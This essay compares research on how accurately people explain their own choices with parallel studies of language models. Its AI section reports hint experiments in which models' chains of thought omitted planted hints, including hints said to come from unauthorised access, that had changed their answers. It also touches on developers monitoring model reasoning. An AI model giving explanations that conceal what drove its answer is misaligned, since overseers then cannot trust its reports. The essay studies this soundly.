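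### Recording reports without endorsing them

Daniel Dennett proposed a policy for handling such reports, which he called heterophenomenology. A researcher records what a person says, takes it to express what she believes about her experience, and suspends judgment on whether the belief is true. The researcher then tries to explain why the person has that belief. She may have it because she is having the experience she describes, or for another reason.

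A researcher following this policy would note that fewer than a third of people in 1942 said they dreamed in colour, then consider whether the others denied it because of grey dreams, poor memory or black-and-white films. Applied to Ruth's answer about the commute, this approach comes close to the mechanism-first policy.

Jack and Roepstorff agree that researchers must stay neutral about a report while they assess it, and they think Dennett's position best represents how cognitive scientists already work. But they want researchers to be more willing to treat reports as evidence about experience, not only about beliefs. Dennett's policy also assumes that each report expresses a belief, but it is hard to say what Marcel's participants believed when they answered "yes" with an eye and "no" with a finger.

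### From an accurate report to an explanation

Suppose Ruth says, correctly, that her heart sank when she looked at the train times. The feeling may have led her to refuse the job, or it may have come after she had almost decided to refuse because of the manager. It could have felt the same in both cases, so even an infallible report of the feeling would not show which one happened.

Jack and Roepstorff think introspective reports give the most direct evidence of what people believe about their experience, less direct evidence of the experience itself, and the least direct evidence of the mental processes involved. Peels lists acting for a reason among the things people are usually thought to introspect, but he defends only reports of how things seem. He chose these because, if introspection is unreliable about how things seem, it is unlikely to be reliable about anything else. But its reliability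 there would not guarantee that people can reliably report their reasons for acting.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon developed methods for using verbal reports in research on problem-solving. They asked people to voice their thoughts as they occurred, without explaining them. Explaining is an extra task that can change how people do the original one and lead them to invent an account of it. When Ruth's friend asks why she refused, he is asking for the kind of explanation Ericsson and Simon tried to keep out of their data.

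## Experiments that plant a cause and ask for the reason

Ruth's friend can't check her explanation against the real cause, because nobody has an independent record of why she refused the job. Experimenters can get round this by supplying a cause themselves. They change something, such as a hint or a set of instructions, for only some participants and check that the two groups behave differently. If they assigned people at random and the difference is too large to be chance, the change must have caused it. They then ask the participants why they acted as they did and see whether anyone mentions what was changed.

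Experimenters need the check on behaviour because a participant who doesn't mention a hint may not have used it. But the check shows only that the hint influenced the group, not which people it influenced.

### Stockings, detergents and electric shocks

In the best-known study that Nisbett and Wilson report, an interviewer showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether position could have affected them, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried look. The researchers found this effect by accident; they had originally planned to influence shoppers by scenting the clothes, which didn't work.

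In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word association task. Those who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the related pairs raised the share of target answers from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box. When the experimenters asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students said they had probably had an effect. These reports were also unreliable, because for some words nobody reported an influence, and for others many more people reported one than the cue could have influenced.

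Still, the figures imply that about half the students who gave a target word after learning the pairs would have given it anyway, so a student who said he thought of Tide because his mother used it may have been right.

Nisbett's earlier shock experiment with Stanley Schachter produced a larger effect. Participants took a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. Some had first swallowed an inert pill after being told it would cause palpitations and trembling hands, which shocks also cause. People who could blame the pill for these symptoms tolerated four times as much current. When the experimenter asked one of them why he had taken so much, he supposed that building radios as a boy had got him used to shocks. Only 3 of 12 said they had put their symptoms down to the pill. When the experimenter then explained the theory, they typically replied that many people probably reasoned that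 way but they had not.

The participants may have been right to reject the theory. But Nisbett and Wilson point out that the explanations they gave would still fail, because something about the pill and its description made the difference and hardly anyone mentioned it.

People also named influences that had no measurable effect. In one study, students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The two versions had about the same emotional impact, but 86 per cent of those who read the description said it had increased the impact. In another study, 55 per cent of students who watched a film while a power saw ran outside said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings, although the average ratings were no lower than in a quiet room. These results are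 weaker evidence than those of the stocking experiment. The average could have stayed the same if the noise lowered some people's ratings and raised others'. The experimenter had also apologised for the noise before asking about it, and Nisbett and Wilson accept that participants may have said what they thought was expected.

### Outsiders give the same explanations

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for a reason judge what would plausibly cause such a decision, rather than consulting a memory of how they decided. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that his worst enemies weren't there.

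If that is right, someone who has only heard about the situation should give the same explanations as someone who was in it. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. They varied five details: whether the applicant was described as attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, and then said how each detail had affected each judgment. Observers, who saw no file, said only how such a detail would affect their own opinion of someone.

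The table gives correlations, where 1 means that two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Judgment | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were very accurate about what influenced their judgments of intelligence, where everyone knows that good credentials ought to count, but the observers were just as accurate (0.98). On the other judgments, the readers had little idea what had influenced them, and the observers did no better.

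This pattern suggests that Ruth's explanation is most likely to be true when the cause is obvious, such as the commute, but then her friend could have guessed it. When the cause is odd, her friend can't guess it and Ruth probably can't report it.

The evidence for such a strong conclusion is thin. Each correlation compares only five averages, one for each detail, so a single unusual figure could change it greatly. Averages are also little help in judging whether any particular reader knew what had influenced her. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that the comparison with observers confounds the test. Two people can reach the same answer by different routes, as when one touches a kettle and another sees the steam. This could explain why readers and observers agree when both are right, but not why they agreed so closely about liking, where both were wrong. Readers with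 direct knowledge of what had influenced them would not make the same mistakes as observers who were guessing.

Later studies found that people explained their own behaviour better than observers did, and a reanalysis of the job-applicant data found evidence that the readers had some access to their own thinking. The claim that observers always do as well is therefore too strong.

### Reasons for choices that people didn't make

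The stocking and detergent studies compare groups, so they can't show that any one person's explanation was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to do this in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. An experimenter showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, he slid the chosen photograph across the table, and the participant picked it up and explained the choice. In 3 of the 15 pairs, he used a conjuring trick with a hidden card to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

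Participants noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13 per cent) at the time. Including people who said later that they had noticed something raised the total to no more than 26 per cent. People noticed somewhat more switches when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the faces looked less alike. Participants who missed a switch usually went on to explain a choice they had not made. Some praised a feature that only the photograph in their hands had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. A few gave a reason that fitted only the original choice, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn face.

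Three raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones followed a switch, and found no difference between those and the ordinary ones. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading of this result, in which ordinary explanations are suspect too and we would need an argument for believing that people report their reasons truthfully. The scores don't establish this, because they show only that a confabulated explanation can sound like any other, not how many ordinary explanations are confabulated.

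The experiment also differs from the stocking study in that the experimenters planted a false outcome and never learned what had caused the original choice. A woman may have known why she preferred the blonde face. When somebody hands her the other photograph and asks why she chose it, she may answer by looking for attractive features in it. She has then given a false reason, but only after being deceived about which face she chose, whereas Ruth's friend doesn't deceive her about which job she refused.

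*Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports the same effect in shoppers who chose between two jams or two teas. The experimenters secretly switched the contents, then asked the shoppers to sample what they thought was their choice again and explain why they had chosen it. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

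Some participants might notice the switch and keep quiet. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the face experiment had ruled out a fear of speaking up, but more recent work makes this less certain. In three experiments, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that participants reported the switch more often when they had reason to think the experimenter was unreliable. They may have looked more carefully or felt freer to point out a mistake. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, present measurements of pupil size and behaviour as evidence that people detect some switches covertly. If so, the low detection rates partly measure what people are willing to say.

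How the experimenter asks also matters. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the procedure but had an expert interviewer help some participants describe how they had chosen. These participants detected 80 per cent of the switches. The researchers conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it with the right mental effort. The result shows that people retain more about their choices than the original experiment brought out. But the detection rate measures only whether people remember which face they chose, which is easier than knowing why they chose it.

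### What people can remember of their thinking

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that researchers such as Nisbett and Wilson asked participants for information they never had. On their model, people can report what they are attending to and, for a short while afterwards, what they have just attended to. If asked about anything else, they have to infer an answer. A researcher can therefore have people think aloud, or ask them right after a task what they remember thinking during it.

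The shock experiment did neither. The experimenter told the participant that he had taken more shock than average and asked why he supposed he had. The participant could suggest an answer without remembering anything, and he had no memory that could settle the question, because he had never compared himself with people who got no pill. Ericsson and Simon also complain that most of the studies left too long a gap before the question, but Nisbett and Wilson say that in almost all of them it came immediately, often within seconds. Both could be partly right, because a few seconds of another task can be enough to push a thought out of short-term memory.

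The results of a classic study by Norman Maier can support both sides. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person holding one to reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, he casually brushed against a cord and set it swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to one cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it while holding the other. When Maier questioned them, fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in several steps did mention it. Those who left it out said the idea had come all at once, so perhaps the hint had passed through their attention too briefly for them to remember.

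Maier also showed some people a useless hint before the real one, by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said that the twirling weight had helped and the swinging cord had not. Forgetting may well explain why they left out the real cause, but they also named a false one, with no sign of doubt.

Ericsson and Simon have strong evidence that people can report the rules they are following. In one card-sorting experiment, people said where they would put each card before placing it, and they put it somewhere else on only 11 of 34,408 trials. In another, the reasons people gave for placing a card matched where they had put it on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. But these tasks were more orderly than deciding whether to take a job. People consciously tried out rules, and announcing a rule gave them a reason to follow it.

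The two sides disagree less than it first seems. Nisbett and Wilson expect accurate reports when the cause is noticeable and plausible, and Ericsson and Simon consider this consistent with their own conclusions. Neither side would expect a very accurate answer if Ruth were asked "Why did you turn it down?" months later, because she may not have attended to the causes of her decision. Her report would be more accurate if her friend had asked her to talk through the offer while she was still considering it.

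### Was position the reason?

Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), set out four conditions that any test of awareness should meet. The questions should be:

- reliable, so that embarrassment or a wish to please doesn't affect the answers;
- relevant, so that they concern the information that actually drove the decision;
- immediate, so that people don't have time to forget;
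- sensitive, so that people get the same cues to help them remember as they had when they decided.

Newell and Shanks argue that the stocking study fails on relevance. People usually look at such a display from left to right. If each shopper compares every pair with the one before and switches when the new pair seems no worse, she ends up with the last one, because all the pairs are identical. Position affects which pair comes last, but she is deciding by comparing quality, so she is right to give quality as her reason and to deny that she chose by position. They compare her to someone who views flats on four successive days and takes the one she saw on Thursday. It would be strange to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice. To show that the shoppers lacked awareness, the interviewer would have had to ask whether they were comparing the pairs in sequence, but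 did not.

This is the most serious objection to the stocking study, but it depends on a decision rule that nobody has shown the shoppers used. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggested a similar one, a habit of waiting to choose until one has seen everything. Even if the objection is right, part of the shoppers' explanation is still false. A shopper who says that the last pair has a finer knit has described what she was comparing, but the knit was no finer.

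Newell and Shanks distinguish the thought that leads directly to a decision from earlier causes of that thought. A man may order spinach because he believes it is healthy, a belief he holds because of something his mother told him years ago. He can explain his order correctly even if he has forgotten what she said. The same distinction could excuse the students who learned "ocean-moon" for not mentioning the pair. It may have brought Tide to mind, but if a student then just said what came to mind, the pair had no further influence on the answer for the student to notice.

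Whether the excuse is good enough depends on what the listener wants to know. "The commute" may be a complete answer if Ruth's friend wants to know what she was weighing. But if the employer wants to know what to change so that candidates accept, an earlier cause such as the manager's coldness matters just as much, and leaving it out will mislead them. A critic who counts every unreported influence as earlier and indirect will never find an unconscious influence, and will no longer be trying to explain why people behave as they do.

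Newell and Shanks conclude that the research they review contains little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014), in *Why decision making may not require awareness*, agree that nobody has established that an intelligent unconscious makes decisions for people. But they worry that readers will infer the much larger claim that unconscious influences don't exist at all.

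### Hints in prompts

Researchers have used the same design with language models by putting a hint in the prompt. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 kinds of reasoning question. In some prompts, the correct answer to every worked example was option A. In others, the user suggested an answer while claiming to be unsure. The models then wrote a chain of thought before answering. When the hints pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. Of the 426 explanations they read that supported a hinted answer, only one mentioned the hint.

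The explanations were often plausible. In one example, the model had to judge whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" made sense. Without the hint, the model's explanation correctly linked the phrase to football, and the model answered that the sentence made sense. With the hint, its explanation linked the phrase to a different sport, and it gave the opposite answer.

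Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers used six types of hint. Some were innocent, such as a user's suggestion or a visual pattern marking the right option. Others would be awkward to admit using, such as an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access to a system. The researchers compared each model's answers with and without the hint, and looked at the cases in which it switched to the hinted answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Both rates were lower on harder questions.

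These rates are higher than Turpin and colleagues' one in 426, but the models, hints and questions all differed, so the gap doesn't measure progress. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the figures can't substitute for tests of newer ones.

### People and models compared

The model experiments have the clear advantage that an experimenter can rerun a model with the planted influence changed and no memory of the first run. She can't ask a shopper to forget her first choice and choose again with the stockings in a different order. Rerunning the model lets her tie the influence to a particular question, while the detergent study could only tie it to a group. A model's answers vary somewhat by chance, so she may need to pay for many runs.

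In both kinds of experiment, people gave a fluent and sensible explanation that left out a cause demonstrably at work. Anyone who accepts self-reports by default would need to know how often they are wrong, and these experiments can't establish that because the experimenters chose causes that were hard to notice, implausible or awkward to admit. Nisbett and Wilson say they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that they predicted badly, since most of the influences they expected to work had no effect and many they expected to fail did work. That makes the selection less damaging than it sounds, but their studies still aren't a sample of everyday decisions. Adam Morris and colleagues found self-reports to be much more accurate when they measured how people weigh the ordinary features of their options.

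The model's 25 per cent is the rate at which it mentioned one planted hint when that hint had changed its answer. Most users' questions contain no such hint, so the figure doesn't mean that three quarters of the model's explanations are false.

The human and AI results also differ in what counts as a failure. Shoppers denied that position had influenced them when the interviewer asked about it directly. In the hint experiments, the experimenters didn't need to ask the model what had influenced it, because they checked whether it mentioned the hint in the reasoning it wrote while answering the question. Omitting an influence is a lesser fault than denying it, and a model that omits a hint might still acknowledge it if asked.

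The most important difference is timing. The shoppers explained a choice they had already made, so their explanation could not have affected it. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model computes its answer from a text that includes that reasoning. The hint may have changed the reasoning about Rooney, which may then have led to the answer. If so, the chain of thought would be part of the real cause, as the comparison of quality may have been for the shoppers, but it would leave out the hint that shaped it. Alternatively, the hint may have fixed the answer from the start, and the reasoning may have made no difference. The text could be identical in both cases, so to tell them apart a researcher would have to alter the reasoning, for instance by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, and see whether the answer changed.

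Because of this timing, developers who monitor the reasoning of deployed models can sometimes learn about an action before it happens. But if a model compares two job offers and recommends one, and Ruth then asks why, the model's reply comes after the choice, as the shoppers' did. Results about chains of thought don't show how accurate that reply will be.

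## Experiments that compare reported and measured decision weights

An experimenter who plants a cause usually picks one that people are likely to overlook. But Ruth was aware of much of what she considered when she turned down the job, including the salary and the length of the commute. Her friend wanted to know how much each had counted. Her refusal alone can't show this, because she would have refused under many different sets of priorities. Researchers can infer her priorities from a long series of choices, then compare them with the ones she reports.

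### From choices to weights

Suppose Ruth makes a hundred choices, each between two jobs that differ in salary, commute and holidays. The experimenter varies these attributes so that the better-paid job often has the longer commute. If Ruth usually takes it anyway, salary counts for more with her than the commute does. To find out how much more, a researcher gives each attribute a weight and calculates the lead of job A over job B:

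D = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃

Here w₁ is the weight of salary, and d₁ is how much better A's salary is than B's, as a fraction of the range of salaries on offer. The other terms are the equivalents for the commute and holidays. In the usual model, the probability that Ruth chooses A is 1/(1 + e^(−kD)), which is one half when the jobs score equally and approaches 1 as A's lead grows. k reflects how consistently she follows the scores. A computer then finds the weights that best fit her hundred choices.

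Suppose the fitted weights are 0.6 for salary, 0.3 for the commute and 0.1 for holidays, and Ruth, who hasn't seen them, reports 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Researchers usually compare the two sets with a correlation, which here is about 0.92.

A high correlation can hide errors in the reported weights. If Ruth had reported 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, she would have been wrong about which attribute mattered most, but the correlation would still have been 0.64. If she had rated the attributes 80, 50 and 30 out of 100, it would have been exactly 1, even though her ratings greatly overstated the importance of holidays. With only three attributes, a high correlation can also come from luck. Someone who assigned 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 at random would reach 0.92 one time in six.

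A weight also doesn't show what decided a particular choice. Suppose job A pays slightly more than job B, by 0.1 of the salary range, but its commute is worse by 0.5 of the commute range. Salary adds 0.06 to A's score relative to B's and the commute subtracts 0.15, so Ruth chooses B because of the commute, even though salary has twice the weight. She could report her weights perfectly and still give the wrong reason for this choice.

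### Homes and films

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies that used this design, with 1,144 participants, of whom 723 made choices and 421 observed. Each chooser made 100 choices between two hypothetical homes to rent or two real films, with a table listing nine attributes of each option. Participants who chose between films had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen, so those choices had a small consequence.

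Afterwards, the choosers rated how much they had cared about each attribute. They also said whether they had used any of three shortcuts: deciding on a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute that counted, or noticing which option was better on an attribute but not by how much. The shortcuts can be used alone, in combination or not at all, which gives six possible methods of choosing. The researchers fitted all six to each person's choices and found that only 40 per cent of people had used no shortcuts. Earlier studies had assumed that nobody used them, so they probably misjudged how much people knew about their own choices.

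The average correlation between a person's fitted and reported weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute and could score close to 1 just by naming it. Without people who relied on a single attribute, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. When the researchers looked only at each person's three most heavily weighted attributes, the averages were 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42, so people knew more than just which attributes they had ignored.

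Participants were less accurate about their method. Between 35 and 47 per cent correctly reported which of the three shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17 per cent expected by chance. Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors by the statistical model used to infer the shortcuts. When Morris and colleagues tested the model on simulated choosers whose shortcuts they knew, it identified the shortcuts correctly only 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

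### Observers and experts

To test whether choosers simply remember their choices and work out their priorities from them, as anyone else could, the researchers paired each chooser with an observer. The observer saw all 100 pairs of options and the chooser's picks, then answered the same questions about her. Only the observers earned a bonus for accuracy, but their average correlation was still lower than the choosers', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. They were also less likely to identify the whole method.

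The choosers passed this test, which is harder than the one Nisbett and Wilson proposed, where observers have only a general description of the situation. The choosers might still have relied on private information other than introspection, such as memories of flats they had rented. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because choosers with more experience of renting or of picking films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in age and background. But the observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes, so they could work out much of what the choosers reported.

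Specialists expected a lower correlation. When the researchers described the home study to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation, the mean prediction was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, nobody went higher, and senior faculty averaged 0.32. The same experts predicted that 36 per cent of choosers would report their whole method correctly, which was almost exactly right, so their pessimism was specific to weights.

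### How far the result extends

Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, though some of this variation is noise because each person's correlation rests on only nine attributes. Morris and colleagues also tested whether traits such as reasoning ability, attention and self-rated insight predicted accuracy. None did after they corrected for the number of traits tested. Anyone who trusts such reports by default will therefore be right about many people but will have no obvious way to identify the others, and people's belief that they know themselves well is little help.

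The studies also made accurate self-reports easier than they often are in ordinary life. Participants were instructed to pay attention to how they were choosing, though they were not told they would have to report it. Both the table and the questions listed every attribute, so participants didn't have to think of possible influences themselves, whereas Ruth does when her friend asks why she refused. Before giving their ratings, participants described in their own words how they had chosen, which is closer to an ordinary explanation, but the published analysis covers only the ratings.

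Even a perfect correlation can't rule out an influence that the experimenter didn't list. If the manager's coldness isn't among the attributes, it gets neither a fitted nor a reported weight, and the two sets of weights can still agree perfectly. The researchers also excluded anyone who picked the option on the same side in more than 80 per cent of choices. This sensibly removes people who click without reading, but it would also remove anyone whom position influenced that strongly. The high correlations are therefore compatible with the stocking study, because people can know how they used the information they were given and still miss an influence from outside it.

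### Jobs, motives and food

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, designed the Knowledge of Weights task to require fewer choices. People choose 14 times among three options with six attributes, then divide 100 per cent among the attributes by how much each one counted. Because 14 choices provide little information about one person, the statistical model also uses the pattern across the whole sample to estimate that person's weights. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was about 0.54 for homes in the first study, between 0.48 and 0.51 for homes, jobs, colleges and romantic partners in the second, and 0.39 for songs in the third.

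These figures measure something different from those of Morris and colleagues, which look better. Morris and colleagues correlated reported and measured weights across all the attributes within each person, so a chooser could do fairly well by knowing what most people care about. Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time and tested whether people who reported higher weights for it than others also had higher measured weights. Knowing what most people care about doesn't help on this test, because making the same guess about everyone produces no correlation.

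When Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who followed their reported weights exactly, the correlations reached only 0.59 to 0.65, because weights fitted to so few choices are imprecise. This was the most that real participants could be expected to score, and they were significantly below it in only one of the four domains. The gap was clearer in how often the reported and fitted weights pointed to different options, which was 14 to 17 per cent of choices for real participants and 6 to 7 per cent for simulated ones.

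Reported weights predicted later choices well. Participants in the first study repeated the task a day or two later with new homes. Weights fitted to the choices in one session predicted about 83 per cent of the choices in the other, and reported weights predicted about 81 per cent. Both predictions used the choices to establish which level of an attribute each person preferred, such as a large or a small garden. If Ruth's friend only wants to know which job she will take next, asking about her priorities may be almost as good as studying her past decisions.

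The reported weights were also more stable than the fitted ones, with an average correlation between sessions of 0.76 compared with 0.47. Cash and Oppenheimer attribute much of the difference to people applying their preferences inconsistently. A person's report may therefore not match her choice because she knew her priorities but failed to follow them. In that case, her report describes her priorities better than it explains her choice.

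People have more reason to flatter themselves about their motives than about their taste in homes. In *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection*, Ryan Carlson and colleagues compared how much people said they wanted various outcomes with the preferences their choices revealed. Across five experiments with 2,191 participants, the reports tracked the choices closely and were more accurate than observers' inferences. When the experimenters shifted people's social preferences, their reports shifted too. If participants had relied on a fixed theory of their own character, their reports would probably have stayed the same. But people whose motives departed from their own standards tended to misstate how much they wanted to help others. Ruth may likewise misstate her motive if she thinks it petty to refuse a job because she disliked the manager.

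By contrast, Farber's *What You Bring to the Table* (2026) found little match between reported and measured weights. In the study, 471 people made 27 choices between foods with nine attributes, then ranked the attributes. Only 12.9 per cent ranked first the attribute that had counted most in their choices, and guessing would have achieved about 11 per cent. This is an undergraduate thesis, and 27 choices may have been too few. Morris and colleagues used 100 because their simulations showed that they needed a large number to measure one person's weights, and Farber could not identify a systematic strategy for more than half the participants. The result is a reason to run a larger study of food choices, but it does little to change the overall conclusion.

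### Giving a language model new preferences

Researchers can give a language model, unlike a person, a random set of priorities and then ask it to describe them. They set the priorities by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024 that the company has since replaced.

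The researchers invented 100 decision-makers and gave each one a different kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo. Each kind of choice had five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and +100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They fine-tuned the models on 50 choices by each character. The training examples included the characters' choices but not their weights.

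The researchers then had the models make new choices for each character and fitted weights to those choices. The fitted weights correlated with the assigned ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had largely acquired the new preferences. In separate conversations, the researchers presented further choices and asked the models only how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the fitted ones at 0.54 and 0.50. Without the fine-tuning, these correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result. The models also couldn't have worked out the weights by rereading their choices, since no conversation contained both choices and reports.

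Plunkett and colleagues further trained the models to state the correct weights for half the characters, which raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. Reports also improved for 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had never set, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The models might have become better at describing how they choose, or they might have learned something simpler about the answer format, such as giving a negative number to an attribute that counts against an option.

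Despite the title of their paper, Plunkett and colleagues decline to say that the models introspected. Fine-tuning a model to choose as Macbeth would may also have trained it to describe Macbeth's priorities correctly, without the model examining how it makes the choice. *Can LLMs Introspect?* calls this retrieving a stored fact about the model's preferences, rather than monitoring the process that produces a decision. The difference needn't matter to a user who wants to know Macbeth's priorities, as long as the stored fact still matches the model's choices.

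### Later models

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All of them learned to choose in line with the assigned weights, with correlations of about 0.9, but only the largest began to report those weights accurately. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up negatively correlated with their choices. In Google's Gemma 4 family, too, only a model with 31 billion parameters reported its weights with strong accuracy.

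Accurate reports also came late in training. Early in one run of the largest Qwen3 model, its choices correlated with the assigned weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in the run, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although no one had trained the model to report anything. Two versions of the same model could therefore make similar choices but differ greatly in how well they explained them, so a developer who had tested only the later version would be wrong to trust the earlier one's reports.

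A language model processes text in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. To find out what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues removed the effects of the fine-tuning from one group of layers at a time. The information about preferences was five or six layers earlier in the version that reported well. They suggest that preferences must be stored early enough for the parts of the model that produce words to use them. Consistent with this, a 14-billion-parameter model reported much more accurately when they restricted the fine-tuning to its early layers.

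They then compared 32 accurate models with 32 inaccurate ones and measured which parts of each model contributed to choosing and which to reporting. The two patterns were more alike in the accurate models, with an average similarity of 0.34 compared with 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. This is some evidence that an accurate report draws on the same stored preferences as the choice, rather than on a separate description that happens to agree with it. It doesn't show that the model monitors its decisions as it makes them, because choosing and reporting could both depend on looking up the same fact about a character.

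Most users ask about a single recommendation from a model not fine-tuned in this way. Freedman and Toni (2026) studied a situation closer to this in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. They had GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each with four attributes, and name the attribute that had mattered most. They fitted weights to many of each model's choices and used them to calculate which attribute should have decided each new choice, as with Ruth's commute.

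The fitted weights predicted 80 per cent of the new choices, but the attribute that the model named matched the calculated one only 61 per cent of the time. Some of these matches could be due to chance. Each option was better on at least one attribute, so at most three could favour the chosen option, and a guess among those would be right at least a third of the time whenever the fitted weights predicted the choice correctly. Agreement ranged from 37 to 85 per cent depending on the model, the subject and whether the model reasoned at length first. Reasoning improved agreement for the GPT-5 and Qwen3 models on all three subjects and reduced it for Ministral on all three.

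Some of the mismatches may not be the models' mistakes, because the calculated attribute is estimated from weights that mispredict a fifth of the choices. Freedman and Toni therefore treat that attribute as a reconstruction rather than the known cause.

### Comparing people with models

Plunkett and colleagues note that their trained models' correlations of about 0.75 are similar to the best human figure of about 0.80. The comparison is rough, partly because the human figure averages a separate correlation for each person, while the models' figure pools the attributes of many different characters. People reported priorities they already had or formed during the task, just after making a hundred choices that they could partly remember. The models reported preferences that researchers had recently given them, without seeing any of their choices.

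The human studies also compared the choosers with observers who had seen every choice. The original experiment on GPT-4o lacks this control. It compared the fine-tuned models with the original models, which had not seen any of the choices. This comparison shows that common sense wasn't enough to guess the weights, but not whether another model could have inferred them just as well from the same choices.

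## Tests of whether an AI model knows more about itself than an observer does

A model can describe itself correctly without any special access to itself. If GPT-4o says that OpenAI made it, the answer probably comes from its training data or its instructions. If it says that it is bad at multiplying three-digit numbers, developers may have corrected its answers many times, or it may be repeating what people write about language models in general. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) uses cases like these to explain why accuracy alone is not evidence of introspection. Another model with the same information could give the same answers.

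Researchers compare the model with an observer, as psychologists did with people choosing homes, and see which predicts the model better. The result depends on what the observer can use. A model could know more about itself than someone who has read one conversation, but less than someone who can question it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) defines strict privileged access by comparison with an observer who sees only the model's input and output text. Binder and colleagues use a second model as the observer and train it on thousands of the first model's answers. Song and colleagues allow the observer any method that takes no more computation than the self-report, including questioning the model.

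### Predicting its own answers

Binder and colleagues asked models to predict properties of their own answers. For example, if a model would complete the phrase "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", and a researcher asks for the second letter of its completion, the correct reply is "u". They also asked whether the model would continue a sequence with an even number, and whether it would choose the more profitable of two options. The model had to reply without a chain of thought. The researchers then gave it the original prompt in a separate conversation to check whether its prediction was correct.

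Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer to that type of question. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

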